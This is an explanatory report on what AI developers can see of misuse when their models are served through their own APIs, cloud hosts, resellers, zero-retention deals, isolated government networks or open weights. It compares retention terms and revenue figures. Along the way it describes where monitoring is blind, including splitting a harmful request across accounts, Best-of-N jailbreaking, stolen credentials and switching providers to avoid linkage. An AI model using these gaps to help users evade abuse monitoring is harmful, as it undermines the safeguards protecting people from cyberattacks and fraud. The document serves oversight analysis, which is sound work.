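# What AI developers can see of misuse when other companies and governments serve their models

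## How requests reach a model and who can see them

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large AI models and sell access to them. Each company is the *developer* of the models it trains, and it forbids certain uses of them. People attempt those uses anyway. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes attempts ranging from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks. Developers respond with *abuse monitoring*, meaning automated and human checks on requests, answers and account behaviour. They publish some of the misuse they catch and promise to keep monitoring models after release.

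A developer can check only the traffic it can see, and how much it sees depends mostly on the route requests take. Cloud companies and governments also run its models on their own systems, and the developer may learn little or nothing about what happens there.

### One request, four routes

Suppose a programmer at a payments firm sends a model the code of a login page and asks it to find a flaw, then write a program that exploits it. Security testers and thieves both often make such requests. The text doesn't show which of them sent it, so anyone who wants to know has to look at the account and its earlier and later requests.

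The simplest route to a model is the developer's own interface, either a chat app or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends text to another). An API request carries the text plus a key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. The developer's servers check the key, measure the text for billing, run the model and return the answer. So the developer holds the text, the billing record and the identity of the firm that owns the account. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, answers and the scores from its automated checks. Because the key belongs to the firm, the developer doesn't automatically get the programmer's name.

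The firm may prefer to buy through a cloud company that it already pays. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, a customer sets up Anthropic's Claude models in Microsoft's portal and pays through Microsoft's marketplace, but Anthropic runs the service. If the customer picks the version on Microsoft's machines, Anthropic uses those machines to store any text it retains, including flagged text for its own staff to review. It keeps classifier scores, identifiers, and usage and billing data on its own systems. In a *developer-run service* like this one, a cloud company bills the customer while the developer processes the text. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a similar product, Claude Platform on AWS, and tells customers that Anthropic processes their data outside AWS's boundary.

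AWS also sells Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where the roles are reversed. Here AWS is the *host*, a company or public body other than the developer that runs the model for customers on systems it controls. AWS keeps each developer's models in dedicated accounts inside its own network, and the developer has no access to those accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Microsoft likewise describes its hosting of OpenAI's models as having "no runtime connections to the model providers". In a *host-run service* like these, the host receives the programmer's text, knows which firm it came from and bills that firm. The developer presumably learns how much the host owes it, and whether it learns anything more depends on their contract.

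A product's name is a poor guide to who handles its requests. In privacy law, a data processor is the organisation that handles data on someone else's behalf. Anthropic's comparison of the AWS products says that AWS handles billing for all of them, but the "inference data processor" is Anthropic for Claude Platform on AWS and AWS for Bedrock. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists two versions on Google Cloud, an "Anthropic managed" one, for which Anthropic is the processor, and a "Google managed" one, for which Google is.

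The last route is an *isolated government deployment*, a model on a government or contractor network cut off from the developer's systems. If the programmer works in a defence agency, the agency or its contractor holds the text and knows who typed it. The developer's billing record may contain only a contract and its price. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its technology, and no "kill switch" for it, once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic had a motive to stress this, because it was fighting the Trump administration's attempt to brand it a supply chain risk, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday. Still, one would expect these limits on a network with no outside connection.

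### The steps of abuse monitoring

Monitoring begins with classifiers, which are models that score text for signs of harm. According to Microsoft's fairly explicit public description, its classifiers assign harm categories and severity levels to prompts and answers. Because one bad score seldom proves much, Microsoft runs further algorithms over each customer's pattern of use. These weigh how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the customer keeps attempting *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get a model past its safeguards), and a high enough score produces a flag.

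Someone must then be able to read the flagged text, which requires storing it. OpenAI's retention period, for example, is 30 days, and Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years.

At Microsoft, another AI model usually then re-examines a sample of the flagged material. An authorised employee reviews it when the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. Companies restrict human review quite tightly. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small set of approved reviewers can open retained conversations, and a log that they cannot alter records each time they do.

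Investigators also try to link accounts, because a person who has lost one account may open another, and a group may spread its work over several. If the evidence holds up, the developer warns the customer or suspends the account. Under the procedure that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, a customer whose requests repeatedly reach high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Some suspensions are mistaken. Banned users filed about 52,000 appeals with Anthropic in the second half of 2025 and won about 1,700, roughly 3 per cent. That percentage isn't the error rate for bans, since people whom Anthropic banned wrongly may never have appealed.

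The last step is publication, either as counts or as a *threat-intelligence report*, a written account of misuse that a company found and acted on. The counts are limited by every earlier step. Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, in the same half-year, and it says it does the detection behind such reports on its "first-party services". Finding and reporting abuse on a host's copy of Claude would presumably be the host's responsibility.

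### Content, identity and linkage

*Content visibility* is access to what users ask and what the model answers. A developer without it can't classify or review that content, or tell the public how an attack worked. If the developer receives usage records, it might notice an unusual surge in volume.

Some arrangements give the developer limited information about misuse without letting its staff read the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems scan stored text that OpenAI's staff can't open. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more. The category and severity may be enough to suspend an account, but they give OpenAI little evidence for working out what the user was doing or noticing that the classifier was wrong.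 Microsoft concedes in its documentation that detection "may be less accurate" when no human reviews the text.

*Identity visibility* is knowledge of which customer or end user sent a request. A developer can classify requests without it, but needs it to suspend only the offending user. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a customer that labels each of its end users with a separate code may lose access only for the suspicious one, while a customer that hasn't done so may lose access for its entire organisation. A developer might well hesitate to cut off a large client entirely. Identity information can also be misleading. Some of the misuse that Anthropic reports came through stolen credentials of business customers. In those cases the developer knows whose key it is but is wrong about who is using it.

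*Linkage* is the ability to connect activity across accounts, services or time to one actor. A careful thief would split the login-page request across several accounts. They might ask one how the login protocol works, ask a second to list common mistakes in code like this, and have a third write a harmless-looking test program. Each request could pass review on its own.

Repeated attempts pose a similar problem. Anthropic's example is Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works. If each variation had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A classifier that scores each attempt separately doesn't use the best evidence of the attack, which is the other 299 attempts.

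Linkage depends on the other two kinds of visibility, because an investigator needs either text to compare or identifiers to match. A company can also usually link only the activity on its own service. If someone uses the developer's interface on Monday and a host's service on Tuesday, each company has records of only one day's use, and neither can connect the two unless they exchange information.

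### Three losses that people confuse

A developer can be unable to see the programmer because a host withholds data, because an application or reseller stands in between, or because the customer has zero data retention with the developer. Each of these hides different information and would need a different fix.

When a host withholds data, the developer can't see what requests contain, who sent them or which ones are linked. The host may still monitor them for misuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS by default keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models for up to 30 days for automated checks, and AWS staff may review what the classifiers flag. However, AWS can compare this traffic only with its own records.

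When requests come through an application or reseller, the developer may receive every word without knowing which user sent it. If the programmer uses a coding assistant that a start-up built on the developer's API, the requests arrive under the start-up's key, mixed with those of its other users. The usual remedy is a safety identifier, a code that the start-up attaches to each request. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a guide from a company that forwards requests to several developers, explains that the code shows which end user a request belongs to without revealing who that person is. OpenAI recommends these codes but doesn't require them, and they don't carry over between its APIs or sessions unless the start-up sends the same value each time. Anthropic has a comparable system, and its *Create User Profile* separates an "application" profile, for an individual end user, from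 a "passthrough" profile, for a company to which a platform resells Claude. All of this relies on the intermediary's diligence, because a blocked user who can open a new account with the start-up gets a new code.

Under *zero data retention*, the developer knows the customer's name and has the text only briefly. Anthropic defines this as not storing prompts or responses at rest after it returns the answer. The text still passes through Anthropic's systems, and for its *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers apply to all traffic, including traffic from zero-retention customers.

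Zero data retention also has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results, and it may keep text that the law requires it to hold or that its safety systems have flagged. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's arrangement. It also offers a looser option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which leaves customer content out of the monitoring logs but still lets some features store data they need to work.

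The main drawback of zero retention is that the developer discards requests that looked innocent, which an investigator would want to reread after a later one looks bad. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually. In cybersecurity, it partly compensates by also blocking individual suspicious requests. Anthropic went further and required 30-day retention for its "Covered Models", the ones it considers capable enough to warrant extra safeguards. It has since given eligible customers a temporary exemption while it builds a system that stores the logs in the customer's own cloud account.

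These losses can combine when a start-up builds its assistant on a host-run service and also chooses zero retention from the host. AWS's *Data retention* describes one such setting, available for models that permit it. Under this setting, AWS writes no request or answer to durable storage and shares none with the developer, so neither company could later reread what the programmer asked.

Developers see the least misuse when they release a model's weights openly. Anyone who downloads the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model on their own computers, so the developer has no log of requests and no account to suspend. A host can still monitor its own copy, but monitoring is less useful because users who dislike it can use the same model elsewhere. That may be why AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's other models but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models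 from this rule.

### Why customers want restricted access

Most customers who don't want anyone reading their requests have ordinary, legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. A request to a coding model can contain source code that a company's business depends on, and OpenAI lists confidential business plans and proprietary research among the material its customers handle.

Privacy law adds obligations that a customer can't waive on its own. US hospitals and insurers need a signed agreement with any supplier that processes patients' records for them. Location also matters in Europe, and Microsoft uses staff inside the European Economic Area to review flagged text from deployments there. Even where the law permits a new supplier to hold data, adding one involves a lot of paperwork. Businesses told Anthropic that they would have to notify all their customers and update contracts.

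Professional confidentiality is stricter still, because it governs which individuals may read a document. Anthropic's customers named privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, and many wanted any human review done by their own employees. Courts can also require companies to keep or hand over stored text. In its public response to the New York Times's demands for user data, OpenAI qualified each of its 30-day deletion periods with the words "unless we are legally required to retain them". A government agency with classified material may be unable to send the text to an outside company at all, whatever that company promises.

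The customer need described in these accounts seems real, since Microsoft was already offering modified monitoring to customers who "don't have the right" to let it store and read their prompts. But the accounts come from companies with something to sell to those customers, and Anthropic published its account alongside client endorsements.

The risk of misuse in zero-retention traffic is hard to estimate. OpenAI grants zero retention only after approval, so the customers who have it are mostly known businesses, which may make misuse less likely. But criminals can use stolen credentials to send requests through an approved customer's account, and vetting a platform that resells access reveals little about the people who use it.

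Leaving aside individual contracts, a developer normally sees about this much:

| Arrangement | Text of requests and answers | Identity | Billing record | Linkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface | Yes | The account holder | Yes | Within the developer's own services |
| Developer's own interface with zero data retention | During processing; afterwards only flagged text and legal exceptions | The account holder | Yes | Weak, mostly from classifier results |
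| Application or reseller using the developer's interface | Yes | The intermediary; its end users only through codes it chooses to send | For the intermediary only | Weak between end users |
| Developer-run service sold by a cloud company | Yes | Account identifiers | Usage and billing data; the cloud company sends the invoice | Within the developer's own services |
| Host-run service | No | Depends on the contract with the host | Presumably what the host owes | None without the host's help |
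| Isolated government deployment | No | The agency, but not its users | The contract | None |
| Openly released weights | No | No | None | None |

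## What cloud companies' terms say they share with developers

What a developer can learn from a host-run service depends on the host's public terms, the developer's own contract with the customer, and private agreements between the developer and the host. According to public documents from autumn 2026, the developer generally doesn't get the text of requests or answers. The main exception is Anthropic's most capable Claude models on Google Cloud, where Google's description of what is shared is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's.

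### Most models

If the programmer at the payments firm sends the login-page request to Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon Bedrock, nobody keeps a copy to review. Under its retention rules as of October 2026, AWS writes nothing to durable storage for that model, whichever retention setting the customer picks. Anthropic also can't get the text from Bedrock's logs, according to documentation quoted on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer forum.

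AWS stores traffic to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days if its classifiers flag it. AWS describes only automated checks on this traffic and doesn't share it with OpenAI. Eligible customers can ask AWS to store nothing.

Microsoft's staff, rather than OpenAI's, review text flagged on Azure, unless the customer has modified monitoring. Microsoft says the copies of OpenAI's models on Azure don't interact with ChatGPT or OpenAI's own API. Someone OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT could therefore presumably open an Azure account without either company noticing the connection.

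The same baseline applies to the version of Claude on Google Cloud that Google runs. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* stated that Anthropic's technology gave it no access to customers' content on either Bedrock or Google's service. The current edition keeps that sentence but adds an exception for Covered Models.

### How Bedrock started and stopped sharing

The exception dates from June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology, and is the version on general sale. Customers had to turn on a setting called `provider_data_share` to use either model on Bedrock. This setting allowed AWS to keep prompts and answers and send them to Anthropic for up to 30 days. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded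 matching language in AWS's service terms of 9 June.

This sharing covered all traffic to the two models, flagged or not, but did not extend to other models used in the same conversation. If Fable 5's safety classifier declined a request and the customer's software then sent it to Opus 4.8, AWS neither kept nor shared Opus's answer. Anthropic could therefore have seen the declined request but not the reply.

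Customers objected quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, who argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and developers. Without that, he wrote, it was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". A German practitioner called the change a deal breaker. Someone handling health data asked whether they would now need a privacy agreement with Anthropic as well as the one they had with AWS. Three days after the launch, AWS withdrew both models at Anthropic's request, but the stated reason was a US export control directive rather than the complaints.

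Fable 5 is back on Bedrock, but content is no longer shared with Anthropic. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the sentence about transferring content to Anthropic was removed from the terms on 2 September. Anthropic dropped a data retention requirement at about the same time, after what Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes as pushback from enterprises.

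AWS now does the reviewing itself, under a new setting, `aws_review`. Customers who turned on the old setting in June can leave it on, and it still unlocks the models, but AWS says the setting no longer sends content to any developer. AWS says it reviews content because some developers require it to conduct human review as a condition of access to their models. So Anthropic stopped receiving the traffic but seems to have still insisted that someone be able to review it. AWS doesn't commit in its documentation to telling Anthropic what its reviewers find.

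Anthropic's contract with customers allows it more access to data than AWS says it provides. Under the current *Service Specific Terms*, customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review what they send to Covered Models, including through Bedrock or Google Cloud. This permission doesn't show that Anthropic receives the data. AWS holds the Bedrock data, so its statement that it shares none of it is better evidence of what happens there now.

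It isn't clear whether AWS requires retention for Fable 5.2, the newest model. Anthropic made it a Covered Model on 9 November and lists it as available on Bedrock, where Anthropic's policy would also call for 30 days of retention. But the latest model on AWS's November list of models that need retention is Fable 5.1.

### Google's feed to Anthropic

Google's documentation still contains a rule like the one AWS dropped. Google Cloud's page *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* classes all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos as "Advanced AI", along with OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google keeps logs of every prompt and answer for these models for up to 30 days, and authorised employees may read flagged ones. Customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also agree to share this data with Anthropic.

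According to Google Cloud's technical instructions, an administrator names Anthropic as the recipient, and Google then sends it the logged requests and answers in real time. Google says some developers want these logs in a tamper-proof form for their trust and safety teams, the staff who investigate misuse. As on Bedrock in June, the logs are sent whether or not a classifier has flagged anything. Customers can switch the feed off, and Google blocks it by default for projects behind VPC Service Controls, a barrier that stops data leaving a customer's network. Those customers have to file a support case to turn it on.

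Anthropic, however, tells customers that data retained through Google's platform "stays in GCP", meaning Google Cloud. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic's systems read the logs inside Google's cloud without copying them elsewhere, or one of the pages may be out of date. Google's page seems the more reliable guide to its own system, since it gives the exact command for turning the feed on and off. But Google's sharing requirement names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it is unclear whether later versions have the same condition.

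Google documents the logging of OpenAI's models on Google Cloud but no such feed, and Anthropic is the only developer on its list of sharing partners. In August, Google Cloud described itself as the only company running automated investigative tools over Advanced AI logs. By November the sentence read "Google and Model Providers", and OpenAI's models had been added to the list. OpenAI might therefore have classifiers scanning the logs inside Google's cloud, but it is unclear from the wording whether OpenAI receives the results.

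Google applies the same rules to Claude Opus from version 4.7 and Sonnet from version 5, but only when a customer uses them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Judging by its name, the programme is for security specialists whose work Anthropic has checked. Full logging therefore covers a verified tester's request for an exploit, but not the same request sent to Opus by a programmer with an ordinary account.

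### Customers who are exempt

Some customers can use the most capable Claude models without any of this retention. Anthropic plans to offer a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would store logs in the customer's own cloud account. Bedrock customers eligible for it have zero data retention until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. Google Cloud also allows exemptions for approved projects.

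In both cases the developer helps decide who qualifies, so Anthropic should at least know the names of the customers whose traffic nobody stores. It hasn't published how many there are, but the number could be large, because Anthropic says it designed the new system with more than 100 customers and consulted every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide.

Anthropic says it may withdraw the exemption in response to misuse. Once the new system is running, automated checks will search a rolling window of each customer's logs for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Flags will go straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. That works well when the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee, but much less well when it is the customer. Anthropic doesn't specify in its announcement whether it will also learn of the flags.

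### Claude services that Anthropic runs in other clouds

Anthropic runs Claude in Microsoft Foundry itself, so these questions about sharing don't arise. But Microsoft hosts some other companies' models in Foundry and is the data processor for them. Two customers using the same portal can therefore have their requests handled by different companies, depending on which model they picked.

InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, bans Anthropic's models in Foundry over how they handle data. Anthropic's reviewers can see flagged text even when the customer chooses the version that runs on Azure's machines, and at the time Claude had no European data zone. According to Anthropic, Fable and Mythos run only on its own infrastructure, so Foundry customers who want those models can't keep the processing on Azure.

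Each answer comes with two request codes, which are useful to investigators because they let support staff trace a request through both companies' systems. But Foundry doesn't support the user profiles that Anthropic uses to tell end users apart. Customers have to create those through Anthropic's own API.

Anthropic also runs Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS launched on 11 May (AWS, 2026). It has the same retention rules as Anthropic's own API. If a company moves to this service from Bedrock, where Anthropic sees none of its requests, its invoices may barely change, but Anthropic will process all of its requests.

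### When the host is also the developer

Google trains the Gemini models and also runs them for cloud customers, but its contracts limit what it can read in much the same way as a separate host's would.

For most Gemini models, automated classifiers check requests. If they flag something as suspicious, Google may log the prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. This applies only to customers on Google Cloud's standard online terms. Customers with a Master Agreement, presumably larger organisations that negotiate their own contracts, are exempt by default. In August, customers on the standard terms could also apply for an exemption, but Google Cloud no longer lists that option for these models.

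Google has stricter rules for one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), whose name suggests it refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Google may log both prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and it keeps the logs inside the customer's own environment. Software turns the text into "anonymized shingles" and looks for patterns. In computing, shingles are short overlapping runs of text that programs compare to find near-copies, so they could help catch hundreds of slight variations on one prompt. This logging covers Master Agreement customers, but Google has no right to have a person read their logs.

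Owning both the model and the cloud therefore doesn't guarantee that a company can see misuse. A bank's contract can prevent anyone at Google from reading the bank's flagged prompts. But Google doesn't need another company's agreement to change the monitoring. The terms don't cover how much Google's cloud staff pass on to Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

### What developers learn without the text

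AWS's service terms, in a copy kept by ConductAtlas, let the company share information with a model's developer about a customer's use of the model, as long as it leaves out the customer's content. The clause seems broad enough to cover how much the customer uses the model and perhaps the customer's name, though it mentions neither.

AWS's terms say that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, may attach metadata to the requests it sends to Bedrock, and that AWS may tell Anthropic which metadata is present. The stated purpose is to attribute usage to products. This could show Anthropic how much of its Bedrock traffic comes from Claude Code, but not what anyone wrote with it.

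In an older version of its abuse-detection page, AWS said that it might compile anonymised classifier metrics and share them with developers. That clause was more useful for safety, because Anthropic could have used the metrics to see whether, for example, attempts at cyber misuse were rising on Bedrock. The current page no longer includes the clause, though AWS could perhaps still share the metrics under its broader permission.

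Customers also give developers some information themselves, either directly or through forms. Anyone deploying Claude in Foundry for the first time has to select an industry. According to an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, Microsoft may also share billing, usage and contact details with Anthropic so that it can contact customers. An industry label is weak evidence of what someone will do with a model, and an attacker can pick a harmless one. Contact details are more useful because Anthropic can use them to question the customer.

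Anthropic is the seller of Claude on Bedrock, and the customer agreement in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires customers to cooperate with its reasonable requests to verify their identity and use. Customers must also tell Anthropic promptly if they believe someone has compromised their account, and Anthropic may suspend access for violations. These powers are fairly strong on paper, but to use them Anthropic needs a reason to suspect a particular customer, and on Bedrock it can't get one from customers' prompts or Claude's responses. A tip from AWS or the customer would be enough.

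AWS has a separate process for child sexual abuse material. It uses automated tools to look for this material in images, may block the request, and may store and review the image to confirm what it is. It may then report the case to NCMEC or another authority. AWS's description of this process doesn't mention telling the developer.

### Logs that customers keep

Customers can also record their own traffic. On Google Cloud, they can save full requests and answers to a database table in their own project. Google Cloud treats this as separate from the feed to Anthropic, and a customer can have either without the other. The instructions don't give Google or Anthropic a right to read the table, though a customer could hand it over during an investigation.

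These logs are most useful to an honest customer whose key has been stolen. The payments firm, for example, could use them to look up the thief's requests. They are little help against a dishonest customer, who can switch the logging off or record only one request in ten. This is presumably why developers want a separate feed that customers can't edit.

Anthropic recommends that customers keep at least 30 days of logs, and for Google-run Claude it points them to this logging service. The service works for Claude only on regional endpoints, addresses that keep a request in one data-centre region. Those endpoints serve only Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. If both pages are current, customers can't use the recommended service with any newer Claude model, including the ones that Anthropic considers most dangerous. They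 could still build logging into their own software.

### The terms side by side

The dates below are those of the versions compared here. "Flagged" means that an automated check marked the text as suspicious.

| Service and models | Terms as of | Text stored | Who may read it | Does the developer get the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude models older than Fable 5 | October 2026 | None | Nobody | No |
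| Bedrock: Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | November 2026 | All, up to 30 days; none for exempt customers until 31 December | AWS staff, if flagged | No |
| Bedrock: OpenAI models, except open-weight ones | November 2026 | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS mentions automated checks only | No |
| Google-run Claude: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | November 2026 | All, up to 30 days, except for exempt projects | Google staff, if flagged; Anthropic, through the feed | Yes according to Google; Anthropic says the data stays in Google Cloud |
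| Google Cloud: GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | November 2026 | All, up to 30 days, except for exempt projects | Google staff, if flagged | No documented feed, but developers' automated tools may scan the logs |
| Google Cloud: most Gemini models | November 2026 | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days; none by default under a Master Agreement | Google staff | Google is the developer |
| Google Cloud: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | November 2026 | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days, in the customer's environment | Google staff, if flagged; nobody under a Master Agreement | Google is the developer |
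| Azure: OpenAI models | Undated | Flagged text | Microsoft staff, unless the customer has modified monitoring | No |
| Foundry: Claude | November 2026 | Depends on the customer's setting; 30 days for Covered Models | Anthropic staff, if flagged | Yes, Anthropic runs the service |
| Claude Platform on AWS | October 2026 | Same as on Anthropic's own API | Anthropic staff, if flagged | Yes, Anthropic runs the service |

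### What the terms can prove

Terms are good evidence of what data the companies permit themselves to share, but weaker evidence of what they actually share. When AWS writes that it "may" share usage information, it might send Anthropic a detailed report every day or nothing at all. A flat statement that AWS doesn't share content is more informative, because customers rely on it and AWS would risk lawsuits by breaking it.

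Even unqualified statements in the terms can be wrong or soon change. In June, AWS gave Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data it retains. By October, the same passage gave Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data nobody retains. In both versions, AWS told customers that nothing had changed for models older than Fable 5. One of the examples was probably a mistake, but a customer reading the page in June couldn't have known that. ConductAtlas also counted 13 material changes to AWS's service terms in 115 days, or about one every nine days.

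The private contracts between cloud companies and developers matter more than the public terms. AWS's remark that developers can demand human review as a condition of access shows that its agreements with them contain safety terms that customers never see. Those terms may or may not require AWS to report serious misuse to Anthropic. A report that named the customer and described the attack, but included none of the text, would arguably fit AWS's public permission to share information that excludes content.

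Informal contact is harder still to rule out. Anthropic designed its new safeguards with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, so staff at these companies know one another. An AWS investigator who finds a hacking campaign on Bedrock could call someone they know at Anthropic, and the call wouldn't appear in any public document. The best public sign of such contact would be a published misuse case that began with a tip from a cloud company.

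## How much use passes through cloud partners

The more of a developer's traffic hosts carry, the more their terms matter. The best public evidence of that share comes from Anthropic's preparations to sell shares. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Share of revenue can differ a lot from share of use, and some of the marketplace revenue came from services that Anthropic runs itself. There isn't enough evidence to estimate OpenAI's share, even roughly.

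### Anthropic's figures

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to file a registration statement describing its finances and risks, usually on Form S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. Before that, Anthropic had published "run-rates and nothing else about its income statement", in the words of AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A run-rate scales a recent period's revenue up to a year, so it doesn't show who sold what.

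Reuters obtained a copy of the confidential draft in September. 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, summarised its findings for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn. Anthropic made 47 per cent of its sales through Amazon and Google in 2025, up from 32 per cent in 2024 and 11 per cent in 2023. The table combines these shares and the newer 48 per cent with the revenue totals from the public filing that Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

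| Period | Total revenue | Share through clouds | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | $120 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | $7.8 billion |

Cloud sales in the first six months of 2026 were more than three times those in all of 2025, but direct sales grew almost as fast, so the cloud share hardly changed. The last two rows may not be strictly comparable, because Reuters' figure for 2025 covers Amazon and Google, while the 2026 figure covers cloud marketplaces in general, which now include Microsoft's. The share going through Amazon and Google alone may therefore have fallen slightly.

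The 48 per cent figure could also go out of date quickly. Anthropic took in $16.956 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to an amended filing of 2 November reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The clouds' share for the nine months would be about 44 per cent if their share of that quarter was 40 per cent, and about 52 per cent if it was 56 per cent.

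These numbers are still much more reliable than a survey or an analyst's guess, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in a registration statement. But the financial statements for 2026 are unaudited, and Anthropic warns on the cover that the prospectus is incomplete and may change. The categories are also meant for investors, who want to know how far Anthropic relies on other companies to find customers and collect payment, and have less reason to care which company's staff can read a flagged prompt.

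### Business customers use the clouds more

The 2025 total includes subscriptions, such as those to Anthropic's chat app. 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), another Chinese account of the confidential draft, puts subscriptions at $789 million and sales billed by usage at about $3.8 billion. If Anthropic sold nearly all the subscriptions itself, the $2.16 billion that came through cloud companies was about 57 per cent of the usage-based sales. So companies that build software on Claude probably did more of their spending on it through cloud companies than directly with Anthropic in 2025.

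Unpaid bills are consistent with this. At the end of 2025 customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60 per cent of it, up from 42 per cent a year earlier. These figures aren't a second measurement of the clouds' share, because many subscribers presumably pay by card in advance and owe nothing, and cloud customers may pay more slowly.

### Dependence on the same companies

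Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, rent it computers, sell its models and compete with it. Anthropic told investors that selling through cloud companies gives it reach it couldn't easily build alone. It also acknowledged that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest, and that these companies can see its prices and commercial terms.

The largest sums in the filings are what Anthropic has committed to pay cloud companies, so they don't measure how much use goes through hosts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum amounts Anthropic has promised to spend over contracts that run into the 2030s: about $121 billion at Google, $110 billion at Amazon and $45 billion at Microsoft. Anthropic can use the rented computers to train models or run its own API. A request to that API may well be processed in an Amazon building, but the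 service is still developer-run, and Anthropic can monitor it.

Depending this heavily on cloud partners presumably makes it harder for Anthropic to insist on seeing more of their traffic. Anthropic has some leverage, since AWS agreed in June to share prompts and answers for the newest models. But customers objected, and Anthropic would lose a lot of money if even a modest fraction of them switched to a rival's model on the same cloud.

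### Gross and net sales

Two developers with identical customer spending can report different shares of revenue from hosts because they book the same sales differently. Suppose customers spend $100 directly with a developer and $100 through hosts, so that half of their spending goes through hosts, and the hosts keep 25 per cent of what they sell. Under *gross* accounting, the developer records the full $100 from hosts as revenue and the hosts' $25 as an expense, so hosts account for 100/200, or 50 per cent, of its revenue. Under *net* accounting, it records only the $75 it receives, so hosts account for 75/175, or 43 per cent.

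Anyone who knows the cut can reverse the calculation. If *b* is the hosts' share in net accounts and *c* is the cut, the hosts' share of customers' spending is *b* / (1 − *c*(1 − *b*)). With *b* at 43 per cent and *c* at 25 per cent, the result is again 50 per cent.

Anthropic uses gross accounting for cloud sales (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). The 47 per cent of 2025 revenue that it attributes to those sales is therefore a share of what customers spent, and needs no correction. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in fees that year, or 16 cents for each dollar of cloud sales. If Anthropic had deducted those fees from its revenue, cloud sales would have made up about $1.8 billion of $4.2 billion, or 43 per cent.

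Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that OpenAI counts only the portion it keeps from some partner sales. The two companies have argued over this. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had told investors and staff that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars. The fees for 2025 were much smaller, but at the same rate they would have reached about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so "billions" is plausible for the full year. The choice of method changes the share of Anthropic's use that goes through hosts by only four or five percentage points.

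Net accounting can understate a host's share of customer spending far more when the developer receives a small portion of it. Suppose a developer licenses its model to a host and receives only 20 cents of each dollar the host's customers spend. If the developer's books show 10 per cent of revenue coming from the host, the host's customers account for about 36 per cent of all spending. A reader who mistook the 10 per cent for the host's share of spending would think the gap in monitoring was minor.

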